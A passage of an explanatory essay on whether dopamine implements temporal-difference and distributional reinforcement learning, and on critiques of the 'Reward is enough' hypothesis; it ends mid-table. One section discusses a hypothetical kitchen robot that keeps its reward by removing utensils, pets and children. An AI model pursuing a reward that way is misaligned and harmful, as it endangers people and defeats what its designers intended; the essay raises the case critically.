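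Qian, Burrell and colleagues used this freedom in 2025 to defend TD learning. They gave mice extra rewards besides those that followed a cue. According to *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, extra rewards without a cue weakened the original association more than extra rewards with their own cue. TD learning can explain this if the mouse assigns a value to waiting. Extra rewards without a cue can come at any moment of the wait, so waiting becomes more valuable and the original cue brings less of an improvement. When another cue announces the extra rewards, waiting without a cue is less valuable. In ANCCR, by contrast, any reward that doesn't follow the original cue should weaken the association, whether or not it has its own cue.

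*What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary on the experiment, concludes that dopamine neurons signal TD errors after all. *Memory erasure* replies that the mice may have treated the two cues as equivalent. Every cued reward would then still have followed "some cue", which would protect the original association. Each side can explain results that seem to favour the other by adding an assumption about how mice divide up the world. To settle the dispute, researchers would need to measure those divisions separately, or commit to an assumption about them before running the experiment.

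*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports a test that depends less on states. In mice, the amount learned from each reward was proportional to the time between rewards. If rewards come ten times further apart, mice learn about ten times as much from each one, so they learn about as much in an hour with 6 pairings of cue and reward as in an hour with 60. The same rule held for punishments. Most models of dopamine learning imply instead that an animal learns more in an hour if it gets more pairings. A retrospective model explains the rule. A TD model could reproduce it by letting the learning rate grow with the gap between rewards, but its defenders would then have to explain why the learning rate grows.

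The two theories may be more similar than the dispute suggests. Vijay Namboodiri, who proposed ANCCR, told Mesa that Campbell and colleagues' results don't "totally rule out" his model, because it also involves calculating the difference in value between the current state and the previous one. He accepts that the results show which neurons do this subtraction.

### Error or learning rate?

In the TD formula, the learner changes a value by η × δ, the learning rate times the error. The standard theory identifies dopamine with δ. In *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023) propose that dopamine acts more like η, setting how much an animal learns from a trial but not the direction in which its behaviour changes. They also think that the animal mainly adjusts its policy directly, according to how quickly it reached the reward, instead of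 first learning values.

Coddington and colleagues trained nine thirsty mice to expect sweetened water after a tone and filmed their behaviour as it changed. Over 800 trials, the dopamine response to the tone grew, but the response to the water didn't shrink significantly. It should have shrunk if dopamine signalled a reward prediction error and the mice were learning to expect the water. Mice with larger dopamine responses in the first 100 trials took longer to collect the water at the end of training, a strong correlation (r = 0.81) that makes sense only if learning faster doesn't always mean learning better. The researchers' computer model, in which a dopamine-like signal set the learning rate, showed a similar relationship, and it performed significantly worse when that signal carried the error instead. They also report that artificial dopamine bursts of natural size had several effects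 that their model predicted and value learning didn't.

Steinberg's blocking experiment seems to count against this view. If the sugar was fully predicted, the error was zero, and a larger learning rate would still produce no learning. But Coddington and colleagues' model learns from errors in performance, such as reaching the water late, and a rat can perform imperfectly even when it knows that sugar is coming. However, their evidence comes from the early stages of one simple task, so dopamine might set the learning rate there and signal errors elsewhere.

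### An error that ignores reward

Not all dopamine neurons respond to reward. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, studied the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part. Mice heard a burst of high or low tones and had to go to the left or right port depending on the pitch. In the ventral striatum, at the front, dopamine responded strongly to reward. In the tail, it responded when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site, and the response did not change significantly when the reward was larger or smaller than expected.

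Greenstreet and colleagues argue that the dopamine signal in the tail of the striatum is an action prediction error, the difference between what the animal does and what it was expected to do in that situation. For example, going left after a low sound is fairly surprising if the mouse does so half the time, but barely surprising if it does so 95 percent of the time. As they would expect, the signal shrank as the mice learned the task, and changes in the mice's speed and turning didn't explain the decrease. When the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, the same movement produced a larger signal again, because the mice had no habit of making it after that sound.

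The signal also affects learning. Mice whose dopamine neurons to this region had been destroyed learned more slowly and never performed as well as the others. Artificial dopamine bursts timed to a choice biased mice towards repeating that choice after the same sound when delivered in the tail of the striatum, but not in the ventral striatum. On its own, such a signal would reinforce whatever the animal already did, good or bad. The researchers' computer model suggests that the mouse first learns from reward prediction errors which choice is rewarded, and action prediction errors then turn that choice into a stable habit.

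### Prediction errors without TD learning

Even a real reward prediction error doesn't have to come from TD learning. Steven Byrnes argues this in *Big picture of phasic dopamine*, using the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly's PVLV model. Byrnes suggests that one brain circuit learns to predict upcoming reward and corrects itself when the actual reward arrives. This is supervised learning, in which a learner compares its output with a correct answer. Subtracting the prediction from the reward gives a prediction error. The circuit doesn't have to pass value back from one moment to the moment before, the step that defines TD learning.

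In the worked example of the light and the juice, the two errors always added up to 1 during training. But in real animals, according to Byrnes, the dopamine response to the light grows faster than the response to the juice fades. This is easier to explain with a system that learns about the light and the juice separately than with simple TD learning.

In January 2023, Byrnes added a note saying that the essay has important errors, mostly about which brain structures do what, and directing readers to a later series of posts. That series describes the brain's longer-term predictors as a kind of hybrid between TD learning and supervised learning, so the essay's claim that no part of the brain does TD learning is stronger than his later view. Campbell and colleagues' circuit is also hard to reconcile with that claim, because the dopamine neurons responded to changes in the D1 neurons' activity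 when there was no reward. But the essay's basic point still holds, because a neuron that fires at surprising juice and pauses when expected juice is missing shows that the brain has a prediction without showing how the brain learned it.

### What is left of the premise

The claim that dopamine carries prediction errors has held up best, though in a broader form than Schultz and colleagues gave it. Jeong and colleagues say their results are compatible with prediction errors in general, and ANCCR includes errors about how often events happen. The dopamine signal in the tail of the striatum is a prediction error about actions. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) reports prediction errors about cues with no value. Coddington and colleagues are the main dissenters. But the broader claim gives less support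 to RL in particular, because a learner can correct its predictions without any reward.

Researchers still disagree about whether the brain runs TD learning. There is good evidence that one dopamine circuit can compute something close to a TD error, but much weaker evidence that animals normally learn about reward this way. Uchida, whose laboratory produced much of the evidence for TD learning, told Mesa that he doesn't claim all reward learning depends on TD learning, or even on dopamine.

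Dopamine in the tail of the striatum and dopamine in the ventral striatum respond to different events and drive different kinds of learning, so dopamine is not one uniform signal. Some of the variety among dopamine neurons may still be useful to an RL system, if different neurons predict different parts of the range of possible rewards. The neurons may also compute different signals in the same way, since Campbell and colleagues found the same kind of subtraction in three parts of the striatum.

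The two arguments about AI require different versions of the premise. The validation argument depends on a match with a particular algorithm. If ANCCR is right, the brain still learns from reward, but not with the algorithm Sutton and Barto developed, and the match is much less striking. The argument that reward shapes values without becoming the thing valued requires only a signal that changes the learner when an outcome is better or worse than predicted. Steinberg and colleagues' experiments support this weaker claim, whether or not the signal is a TD error.

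## Did later matches between AI algorithms and dopamine make the case stronger?

In the worked example, the light always led to the same drop of juice, so one number was enough to predict it. Most rewards are less certain. If a feeder gives 0 half the time and 10 the other half, basic TD learning predicts 5, an amount it never gives. In 2017, Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos published a version of distributional RL, in which the learner predicts the range of possible rewards and how likely each one is. In 2020, Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues reported in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* that dopamine neurons in mice seem to do something similar. Hassabis, who had made the validation argument between the two papers, was a co-author of the second.

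### An optimist and a pessimist

A basic TD learner corrects its prediction by the same fraction of the error whether the surprise is good or bad. Distributional TD learning uses many predictors at once, each with one learning rate for positive errors and another for negative errors:

new V = old V + η⁺ × δ, if δ is positive

new V = old V + η⁻ × δ, if δ is zero or negative

Suppose an optimistic predictor has η⁺ = 0.3 and η⁻ = 0.1 and starts by predicting 5 from the feeder. If 10 arrives, the error is 5 and the prediction rises by 1.5. If nothing arrives, the error is −5 and the prediction falls by only 0.5. The prediction therefore drifts upwards until the rises and falls balance at 7.5, where a reward of 10 raises it by 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75 and a reward of 0 lowers it by 0.1 × 7.5 = 0.75. A pessimistic predictor with the two rates swapped ends up around 2.5.

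| Predictor | η⁺ | η⁻ | Prediction after training | Error if a reward of 5 arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 0.3 | 0.1 | 7.5 | −2.5 |
| Basic TD | 0.2 | 0.2 | 5 | 0 |
| Pessimistic | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.5 | +2.5 |

The last column shows what to look for in a brain. The same reward can produce a negative error in one predictor and a positive error in another, whereas in basic TD learning every predictor has the same error.

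For this feeder, each prediction comes to 10 × η⁺/(η⁺ + η⁻), so many predictors with different ratios would spread out between 0 and 10. If the feeder always gave 5, they would all settle on 5. The spread distinguishes a gamble from a sure thing with the same average, which a single prediction can't do. The optimistic predictor's prediction is still realistic, because it stays within the range of rewards the feeder gives.

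Dabney and colleagues report that distributional methods can at least double the performance of deep learning systems. Their agent used 200 predictors to play 57 Atari games. Botvinick, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and Its Neuroscientific Implications*, say that the improvement appears when RL trains a deep neural network but not in simpler forms of RL. It isn't obvious why these methods should help an agent whose only goal is the highest average reward, but part of the explanation seems to be that predicting many possible outcomes forces the network to form a richer internal description of each situation.

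### Neurons that disagree about the same drop of water

Dabney and colleagues reanalysed recordings from Uchida's laboratory at Harvard. Mice received one of seven amounts of water, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres, and couldn't tell which amount was coming. The researchers estimated a reversal point for each of 40 dopamine neurons from five mice. The reversal point is the amount of water at which a neuron's response changes from a pause to a burst. In basic TD learning, every neuron should have the same reversal point, because they all share one prediction.

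The reversal points varied. Some neurons changed from pause to burst between the two smallest amounts, and others only between the two largest. When 5 microlitres arrived, 13 of the 40 neurons fired significantly above their usual rate and 10 significantly below it. Differences between mice can't explain all of this variation, because in the mouse with the most recorded neurons, 6 of 16 fired above their usual rate and 5 below it. Reversal points estimated from a random half of the trials also predicted those from the other half (r = 0.58), so the differences weren't just noise.

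A task with other mice gave a similar result. Three odours signalled 10, 50 and 90 percent chances of water. Some neurons responded to the 50 percent odour almost as if water were certain, and others almost as if it weren't coming. Of 31 neurons, 10 were significantly optimistic and 9 significantly pessimistic. Basic TD learning would have produced about three such neurons by chance.

Noisy data could also make neurons' reversal points appear to differ even if every neuron made the same prediction, provided some responded more strongly to good surprises and others to bad ones. Dabney and colleagues simulated this possibility, but it didn't reproduce another pattern they saw in the mice, where neurons that responded more strongly to good surprises also had higher reversal points. That pattern matches the worked example, in which the predictor with the larger η⁺ ends up expecting more. Fitting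 straight lines to curved responses could have created the same pattern, so the researchers repeated the analysis with curves, and the pattern remained.

Finally, the researchers treated each neuron's reversal point as a learned prediction and used the neuron's responses to good and bad surprises to work out how optimistic that prediction was. From these estimates they reconstructed a distribution of rewards with several peaks, close to the one the mice had experienced. The same procedure failed on a simulation of basic TD learning.

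The analysis required some choices, such as ignoring the first 200 milliseconds after the water arrived, when neurons responded to the click of the feeder regardless of the amount of water. Neir Eshel and colleagues had published the recordings from the water task in 2016, in a paper whose title describes dopamine neurons as sharing a "common response function". Dabney and colleagues reply that averaging across neurons, the usual method, hides the differences between them.

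### Is this match better evidence than the first?

Sutton and Barto had worked partly from animal behaviour, so finding their algorithm in animals was less surprising than finding distributional RL, which became popular because it scored well on video games and was only later looked for in the brain. The distributional prediction was also riskier, because the standard dopamine theory predicted that the neurons would all signal the same prediction error. Its success therefore supports the distributional theory more than a prediction shared by both theories would have.

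However, the two discoveries weren't fully independent. Distributional TD learning only adds the use of many predictors to TD learning, which drew inspiration from animals. Neuroscientists had also been working on a related idea. In the 2016 paper *Learning Reward Uncertainty in the Basal Ganglia*, John Mikhael and Rafal Bogacz modelled how a group of brain regions that includes the striatum could learn how uncertain a reward is. Dabney and colleagues cite this model as a possible second mechanism.

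The strength of this evidence also depends on how many algorithms researchers have compared with the brain. AI laboratories have many successful algorithms and neuroscientists have many recordings, so some will match by chance, and those matches will seem more meaningful if people report only the successes. This worry is weaker here because Dabney and colleagues confirmed several connected predictions, and a chance resemblance would be unlikely to satisfy them all.

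In a DeepMind blog post, Dabney and Kurth-Nelson applied the validation argument to the discovery, writing that it gives "increased confidence that AI research is on the right track". The recordings came from mice, but a later study, *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex*, found a similar code in single neurons of the anterior cingulate cortex, at the front of the primate brain, which at least brings the evidence closer to people.

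The match is good evidence about which kind of RL the brain uses, if it uses RL at all. It has the same weakness as the first match as evidence that RL is central to general intelligence. A brain that used RL only for habits and appetites would still benefit from distinguishing a reliable water hole from one that is often dry. AI researchers also had little need for reassurance about this algorithm, because it already outperformed competing algorithms on Atari games.

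### Spread, timing and the striatum

If the brain learns a range of possible rewards, some record of that range should exist outside the dopamine neurons. Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, looked for it in the striatum. Mice smelled odours that signalled no water, exactly 4 microlitres, or an equal chance of 2 or 6. The last two have the same average, and the mice licked equally in anticipation of both. In the preprint's recordings from 13,997 neurons in 12 mice, the overall pattern of activity still differed between the fixed amount and the gamble. The patterns were also more similar for two odours that both signalled the gamble than for a gamble odour and a fixed-amount odour.

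Lowet and colleagues call this the first direct evidence of distributional RL in a mammal's brain. They suggest that D1 neurons in the striatum mostly represent the larger possible rewards, while D2 neurons, which have a different dopamine receptor, mostly represent the smaller ones. When they switched each type on or off with light, the changes in the mice's licking fitted this model better than most alternatives.

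Lowet and colleagues also destroyed dopamine neurons on one side of the brain in five mice before training. On the damaged side, the striatum distinguished the gamble from the fixed amount less well, as expected if dopamine teaches it about the spread of rewards. It was also worse at telling the odours apart, which fits the idea that distributional learning enriches a brain's internal descriptions as it does a neural network's. But it distinguished water from no water as well as the healthy side did. They suggest that some dopamine neurons may have survived, that the information may have come from the other side of the brain, or that animals may not need dopamine to learn average values. If animals don't need it for that, the experiment supports the distributional theory but weakens the older theory it builds on, in which dopamine teaches average values.

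Dopamine neurons also differ in how steeply they discount delayed rewards. In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) recorded from 50 dopamine neurons in eight mice. The mice smelled one of four odours, each followed by water after a different delay, from 0.6 to 9.4 seconds. Some neurons responded much less to odours that signalled a long delay, while others responded only a little less. Each neuron therefore seemed to have its own discount factor, γ, and neurons that discounted steeply in this task also tended to do so in another.

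An agent can learn more with several discount factors than with one. If the discount factor γ is 0.5 per second, a reward of 4 in one second and a reward of 8 in two seconds both have a value of 2. If γ is 0.9, their values are 3.6 and about 6.5, so an agent that uses both discount factors can tell the smaller, earlier reward from the larger, later one. In simulations, agents with three discount factors were better than agents with one at reporting when a reward would arrive, whatever its size.

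According to the AlphaGalileo press release *An algorithm reveals how our brain is motivated*, Alexandre Pouget developed the mathematics first and his Harvard colleagues then applied it to their data. But Pouget is a neuroscientist, and earlier models of the brain had already combined many discount factors. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009) did so in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* to explain why people and animals discount delays in a way that a single γ can't reproduce. This match is therefore weaker evidence than Dabney's that engineers and evolution arrived at the same solution separately.

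Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025) studied the timing and amount of reward together in *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*. A news summary, Particle.news' *Dopamine Neurons Chart Two-Dimensional Reward Maps and Multi-Timescale Learning*, reports that the neurons' activity within 450 milliseconds of a cue mapped when rewards were likely to come and how large they would be. Some neurons responded mainly to timing, others mainly to amount, and many to both. Uchida's laboratory contributed to Dabney's, Lowet's and Masset's studies, so results from other groups are especially useful.

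The neurons' variety has other possible explanations. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that in rats, dopamine signals reflect shorter time horizons towards the upper, outer part of the striatum. Neurons could therefore differ because they send signals to regions that do different things. But different time horizons alone can't easily explain the optimistic and pessimistic neurons. In Dabney's odour task the delay was always the same, so a neuron's discount factor would shrink its responses to the 10, 50 and 90 percent odours in equal proportion, and the middle response would keep the same relative position between the other two. Lowet and colleagues mention further accounts of Dabney's data, some of which cast doubt on whether the neurons represent probabilities at all. They add that researchers still disagree about whether such variety calls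 for revising prediction-error theory or replacing it.

### A slow learner that trains a faster one

None of this makes dopamine-driven learning any faster. A person can work out the rule of a simple card game in a few rounds, while RL systems may need thousands of attempts. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Jane Wang and colleagues developed the reply, which Hassabis and colleagues had also suggested, that dopamine slowly trains a faster learner in the prefrontal cortex.

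Botvinick, Wang and colleagues describe the simulations behind the proposal. A network repeatedly chose between two options, like a gambler with two slot machines, and each problem lasted 100 choices. Each option's chance of giving a reward changed from problem to problem, so the network couldn't memorise which one was better. Ordinary RL gradually adjusted the network's connections over many problems. Those connections included loops, which let the network's activity carry information about earlier choices and rewards.

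After training, the network could solve new problems of the same kind without further changes to its connections. If choosing left was rewarded several times, the network's activity changed in a way that made it more likely to choose left again. Slow RL had in effect produced another RL algorithm that ran in the network's activity. This is known as meta-reinforcement learning. Botvinick and colleagues add that something like model-based planning can also emerge from model-free training, which would help with both the slowness and the inflexibility of basic TD learning.

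The brain data came from earlier experiments by other researchers. In one, Ethan Bromberg-Martin and colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys during a task in which the values of two targets sometimes reversed. A monkey that finds the left target no longer gives a reward can infer that the right one now does, before trying it. A basic model-free learner can't do this, because it updates only the value of the target it has just tried. The monkeys' dopamine responses reflected the inferred values as well as the experienced ones, and the error signal in the simulated network showed a similar pattern.

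In the simulation, a slow learning process produced a fast learner, which answers the claim that slow learning can't be important to fast learners. But the network learned quickly only after practising many similar problems, and it may not learn as quickly on an unfamiliar kind of problem. People seem to do better, but the comparison isn't straightforward because they have also had years of practice at solving problems in general.

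The match with the monkeys is also less specific than the match with distributional RL. A TD learner that already treated "left is rewarded now" and "right is rewarded now" as different situations could also infer the new values, without slow training of the prefrontal cortex. A better test would be to block dopamine-driven changes to connections in the prefrontal cortex, either while a monkey is still practising a type of problem or after it has mastered it. If Wang and colleagues are right, early blocking should prevent the monkey from becoming a faster learner, while late blocking should leave its fast learning largely intact.

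## Does the "Reward is enough" argument depend on dopamine?

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), one of the boldest cases for RL as a route to general intelligence, does not use the dopamine finding. It argues from what pursuing a goal in the world requires. The body of the paper never mentions dopamine, although all four authors, including Sutton, worked at DeepMind, where Hassabis and his colleagues had made the validation argument four years earlier.

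### A hypothesis and a conjecture

Silver and colleagues hypothesise that all the abilities people associate with intelligence can be understood as ways of getting more reward. A squirrel whose only goal is to keep its hunger down still has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember the places, and mislead rivals who might steal them. Because it would go hungry without these abilities, it doesn't need a separate goal for each one.

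"Reward is enough" argues that even an arbitrary reward could produce intelligence. It imagines an agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects. The agent could start by picking up pebbles on a beach, but to get many more it might have to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help, quarry and shape new pebbles, or found a company. Silver and colleagues conclude that many different rewards would call for similar abilities if the environment is complex enough. This hypothesis is stronger than the familiar point that a designer can, in principle, induce any behaviour by rewarding it.

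The AI example in "Reward is enough" is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. Its reward was 0 until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had worked separately on openings, tactics and endgames, and had trouble fitting the parts together. AlphaZero learned all these skills by learning to win, and also found new opening sequences. The same method produced different skills in chess, such as keeping the king safe.

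AlphaZero also illustrates a second claim. Silver and colleagues conjecture that a powerful enough agent, learning by trial and error to maximise reward in a rich enough environment, will in practice become generally intelligent. They don't guarantee that a reasonable amount of experience would be enough, and they accept that the agent would fail to learn in some artificial environments.

The hypothesis could be true even if the conjecture is false. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had time to learn anything about lions. Running keeps it alive, so its behaviour fits the hypothesis. But the behaviour isn't evidence for the conjecture, because it came from evolution rather than from the gazelle's own learning.

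### What dopamine could add

Silver and colleagues come closest to discussing neuroscience in a passage about evolution. They write that natural selection "may explain" the brain a baby is born with, and that trial-and-error learning may explain how it becomes an adult's brain. This learning would maximise an intrinsic reward, which the learner generates for itself. They cite no brain recordings for either suggestion.

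The dopamine finding could fill part of this gap. Silver and colleagues say that one might expect to find methods for maximising reward in natural intelligence, and a TD-like error in the brain looks like part of such a method, so it gives the conjecture some support. As with the validation argument, the support is weak, because the recordings don't show that this kind of learning is enough to produce abilities like seeing, reaching and remembering, which Schultz's monkeys already had before the experiments.

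The dopamine finding gives no support to the "Reward is enough" hypothesis. Two squirrels could be equally good at burying and recovering nuts, one because it was born with the skill and the other because it learned through dopamine. The hypothesis fits both equally well, because the skill keeps each squirrel from going hungry. Recordings from their neurons could show which squirrel had learned, but they wouldn't make the hypothesis any more or less likely. The hypothesis could also still be true if ANCCR, the rival account of dopamine, turned out to be right about how animals learn.

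Sutton made a similar distinction in his 2021 interview with AIhub. Hanson thought "Reward is enough" should have discussed how a learner builds models of the world, and Sutton replied that it couldn't, because the paper was about the problem, not methods for solving it. Hanson was also the one who brought up dopamine. Sutton answered that dopamine is the TD error but didn't offer this as evidence for the paper.

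Some readers have linked the paper to dopamine themselves. *Reward is not enough*, a commentary on the paper from Interconnects, opens with dopamine as an apparent example of a single brain signal behind human goals. It then expresses doubt that one reward function could serve a whole society, whose members value different things.

### Could the hypothesis fail?

Herbert Roitblat objects in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* that the hypothesis is circular. Silver and colleagues describe intelligence as a flexible ability to achieve goals and measure success by reward. Roitblat compares this to explaining wealth by the accumulation of money. Sutton came close to agreeing when he told Hanson that anything with a general computational ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition".

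The claim about simple rewards keeps the hypothesis from being only a definition, because someone could discover that a pebble collector doesn't need language. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, makes this kind of objection to another of the paper's examples, a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness. Silver and colleagues say that such a robot would need social intelligence to encourage young children to make less mess. Glukhov answers that it could instead get rid of the utensils, the pets and the children, which would keep the kitchen clean for good. To prevent this, a person would have to impose rules, and those rules would come from human intelligence, not from the reward.

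A robot would still need considerable skill to carry out Glukhov's plan, so his example doesn't show that a simple reward would fail to produce intelligence. But it shows that the abilities needed to get a reward depend on the easiest way of getting it, so listing what a well-behaved kitchen robot would do isn't a reliable way to find out what a reward-maximising one would learn.

Glukhov also argues that people don't behave like reward maximisers. Some turn to crime even though, he says, other work would bring them much more money over a lifetime. Silver and colleagues never claimed that money is the reward, so they could reply that crime also brings excitement or status. When discussing entrepreneurs, Glukhov answers a similar reply by arguing that once the reward includes everything a person might care about, nobody can say what the person is maximising.

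The hypothesis can be disproved only if someone specifies the reward beforehand. Silver and colleagues can do this for AlphaZero, because programmers wrote its reward. For a squirrel, they suggest satiation, survival time, avoiding pain and reproductive success as possible rewards, and say that any of these would produce similar abilities. This makes their argument more general but harder to disprove by studying squirrels.

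### One number for every goal

Silver and colleagues treat reward as a single number at each moment. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues argue that intelligent agents need several numbers because their goals can conflict.

The usual way to combine goals is to give each one a weight and add up the weighted scores, but this can rule out sensible compromises. Suppose an animal can visit one of three places today. The first has 10 units of food and no water, the second has 10 units of water and no food, and the third has 4 of each. With weights of one half each, the places score 5, 5 and 4. Any other weights that sum to 1 raise one of the first two scores above 5 and leave the third at 4. The animal therefore never chooses the third place, even if it needs both food and water to get through the day.

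A single number can still solve this problem if the reward depends on the animal's condition, so that water is worth more to a thirsty animal. Brains appear to work this way. Vamplew and colleagues point out that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which seems to represent value, is higher for food when an animal is hungry. They take this as evidence against a single objective because the "exchange rate" between food and water keeps changing, but food and water can still be compared on a single scale when their values change.

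Their other arguments are harder to answer. If an animal prefers any increase in safety, however small, to any amount of food, and safety can vary continuously, no single number can represent its preferences. An agent that receives only a total reward also can't tell how much came from food and how much from water. If its needs change, it may have to relearn from scratch, whereas an agent that keeps the rewards separate can learn about several goals at once and switch between them.

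Sutton told Hanson that people trade off such goals all the time, for example when they realise that if they buy a fancy car, they can't afford a nice place to live. He thinks these are really choices between ways of getting one reward. But he called the idea of a single reward number his "null hypothesis", a starting assumption he intends to keep for as long as he can.

Vamplew and colleagues discuss dopamine to answer anyone who might take it for the brain's single reward. They reply that the brain can have many kinds of goal even if it uses one chemical to learn about them. The action prediction errors in the tail of the striatum support this, since dopamine there doesn't track reward. But the dopamine neurons in Schultz's early experiments gave the same burst for juice and apple, which suggests that the brain puts at least some rewards on a common scale.

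### A task that no reward expresses

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves a limit on what Markov rewards can express. These rewards depend on the current situation, the action and perhaps the next situation, but not on anything earlier. Satinder Singh and Doina Precup, two of the four people who wrote *Reward is enough*, also co-wrote this paper.

One of their examples has the same structure as this household problem. Each evening a robot goes through the front door and then the back door, and shuts each one or leaves it open. Its owner doesn't mind one open door, but two cause a draught, so the owner wants the first three combinations in the table to be equally good and the last one to be worse. The robot gets a reward of a for shutting the front door or b for leaving it open, and then c for shutting the back door or d for leaving it open.

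| Front door | Back door | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut | Shut | Yes | a + c |
| Shut | Open | Yes | a + d |
| Open | Shut | Yes | b + c |
| Open | Open | No | b + d |

If the first two totals are equal, then c = d. If the first and third are equal, then a = b. Then b + d = a + c, so the draughty house gets the same total reward as the others. No choice of four numbers avoids this, even if the second reward is discounted.

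The owner can solve this in two ways. The first is to accept that some good combinations may score higher than others. If each shut door earns a reward of 1 and each open door earns 0, the totals are 2, 1, 1 and 0, and the house with both doors open scores lowest. The second is to include what the robot did at the front door in its description of its situation at the back door, so that the reward can penalise only the second open door.

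*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses a case with two policies that differ only in what the agent would do in a situation it never reaches, like two drivers who always take the motorway but would behave differently on a country road. No Markov reward can rank one policy above the other, because both collect exactly the same rewards. Using several rewards instead of one helps with some of these problems. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several Markov rewards together can pick out any set of policies that involve no randomness.

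These results count against the "reward hypothesis", the older idea that every goal amounts to maximising total reward. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) list it among their field's dogmas in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. In a talk in Edinburgh, *The Reward Hypothesis*, Abel (2025) reported a proof that, on one interpretation, the hypothesis holds exactly when five conditions are met.

Silver and colleagues explicitly separate this idea from their own. They ask what abilities would come from pursuing one reward, such as food or pebbles, and that reward can produce intelligence even if some other goals can't be expressed as rewards. Their definition of an environment also lets the reward depend on everything that has happened so far, so the robot's second open door would not be a problem for their hypothesis. Abel and colleagues' proof does not refute the hypothesis, though it shows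 that there are goals a designer could not give an agent through a standard reward.

### What the learner starts with

AlphaZero's reward was simple, but its designers gave it a lot of other help, including, as Roitblat notes, the rules of the game, a way to represent the board and the possible moves, and a method of searching ahead. The program never had to learn that it was playing a game, or that it couldn't pile up the stones. He argues that reward can only select among options that already exist, which is why a mouse in a cave doesn't learn to fly like a bat.

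This slightly underrates reinforcement learning, because a learner can combine familiar actions into sequences nobody has tried, as AlphaZero did with its openings. But success at Go is weak evidence of what reward would achieve in an environment where nobody has defined the problem so clearly.

Evolution has given animals a different advantage by shaping the reward itself. According to Vamplew and colleagues, even the reward for eating salt draws on taste, internal signals about what the animal has swallowed, and sensors that monitor the blood. Steven Byrnes suggests in *Reward Is Not Enough* that the brainstem and hypothalamus, which calculate the brain's reward, do not learn. If they learned to maximise a signal that they also calculated, they could make it larger whatever the animal was doing. On this view, a squirrel learns useful things partly because its evolved reward already favours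 them.

Silver and colleagues reply with the example of a pebble collector, an agent whose reward is as crude as possible. But there is no example of such an agent in nature. Evolution can be said to have a simple objective, reproduction, but it works on whole populations over many generations. A single animal learns within its lifetime, but from an elaborate reward. The pebble collector would have to learn from a simple reward, using only its own experience.

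Dopamine recordings can't show how much intelligent behavior depends on the design of the reward. The TD error takes the reward r as an input, so unexpected juice would produce the same burst whether r came from a simple rule or from a complex one that took millions of years to evolve.

### After language models

The strongest AI systems now learn first by predicting text and other data, and then developers train them on reward. Silver and colleagues discussed this possibility in 2021, when language models were already improving rapidly, and argued that prediction can't be enough by itself because it doesn't tell an agent what to do. They also doubted that a fixed collection of data could be enough. For example, they thought a large set of recordings of squirrels collecting nuts probably wouldn't show anyone how to build a nut-harvesting machine.

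The hypothesis is that reward is enough, not that it is necessary, so the success of language models doesn't refute it. Silver and colleagues also allow a reward-maximising agent to learn by predicting its observations, which is part of their reply to the worry that reward carries too little information. But language models now acquire much of their language, knowledge and reasoning by predicting what people have written, before any training on reward. This weakens one reason someone could have had in 2021 for believing the hypothesis, that only the pursuit of reward would bring these abilities together in one system. Later training on reward isn't a clean test of the hypothesis either, because the model already has most of its knowledge when that training starts.

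Sutton still held this view when he spoke to Patel in 2025. That year, he and Silver also argued in their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* for AI systems that learn from their own experience.

*Reward is Enough*, a set of lecture slides from a 2025 McGill University course on RL, hints at a revision with the line "Maybe better: Interaction + Goals are enough" under its title. Replacing "reward" with "goals" would avoid the dispute about single numbers, and "interaction" would keep the claim that a fixed collection of data isn't enough. The slides describe the original paper as a thought experiment and acknowledge that next-word prediction has brought major advances in language. They also describe most environments in RL research as "definitely NOT rich enough", so a failed experiment in one of them would be weak evidence against the conjecture.

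The slides are unsigned. McGill University lists Precup and Isabeau Prémont-Schwarz as the course's instructors, and they divided the lectures between them, according to the introductory lecture of McGill University's *Reinforcement learning (COMP-579)*. Precup probably wrote the line, since the slides are about her own paper. In a signed lecture three years earlier, *Thoughts on Reinforcement Learning for AI*, Precup (2022) cited the paper in support of RL as "a very natural formulation of learning for intelligence". She was still teaching the course in 2026, when the schedule included two lectures on language models and human feedback, with "Reward is enough" in the final session if there was time.

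## How much could a reward signal teach a brain?

Silver and colleagues don't guarantee that an agent could learn from reward in a reasonable amount of time. Other researchers think slow learning is the main weakness of reinforcement learning, because a reward is a single number and a brain has a great deal to learn. They conclude that most learning must come from prediction, since a learner can check its predictions against everything it sees, hears and feels.

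### The cake

Yann LeCun, then the head of AI research at Facebook, compared intelligence to a cake in a 2016 talk. According to Synced, he said "the bulk of the cake is unsupervised learning", with supervised learning as the icing and RL as the cherry. Unsupervised learning uses neither correct answers nor rewards. LeCun (2019) replaced unsupervised learning with self-supervised learning in the comparison.

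The comparison is about amounts of information. A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Slides by LeCun (2017) give these estimates:

| Kind of learning | What the machine predicts | Information per sample |
|---|---|---|
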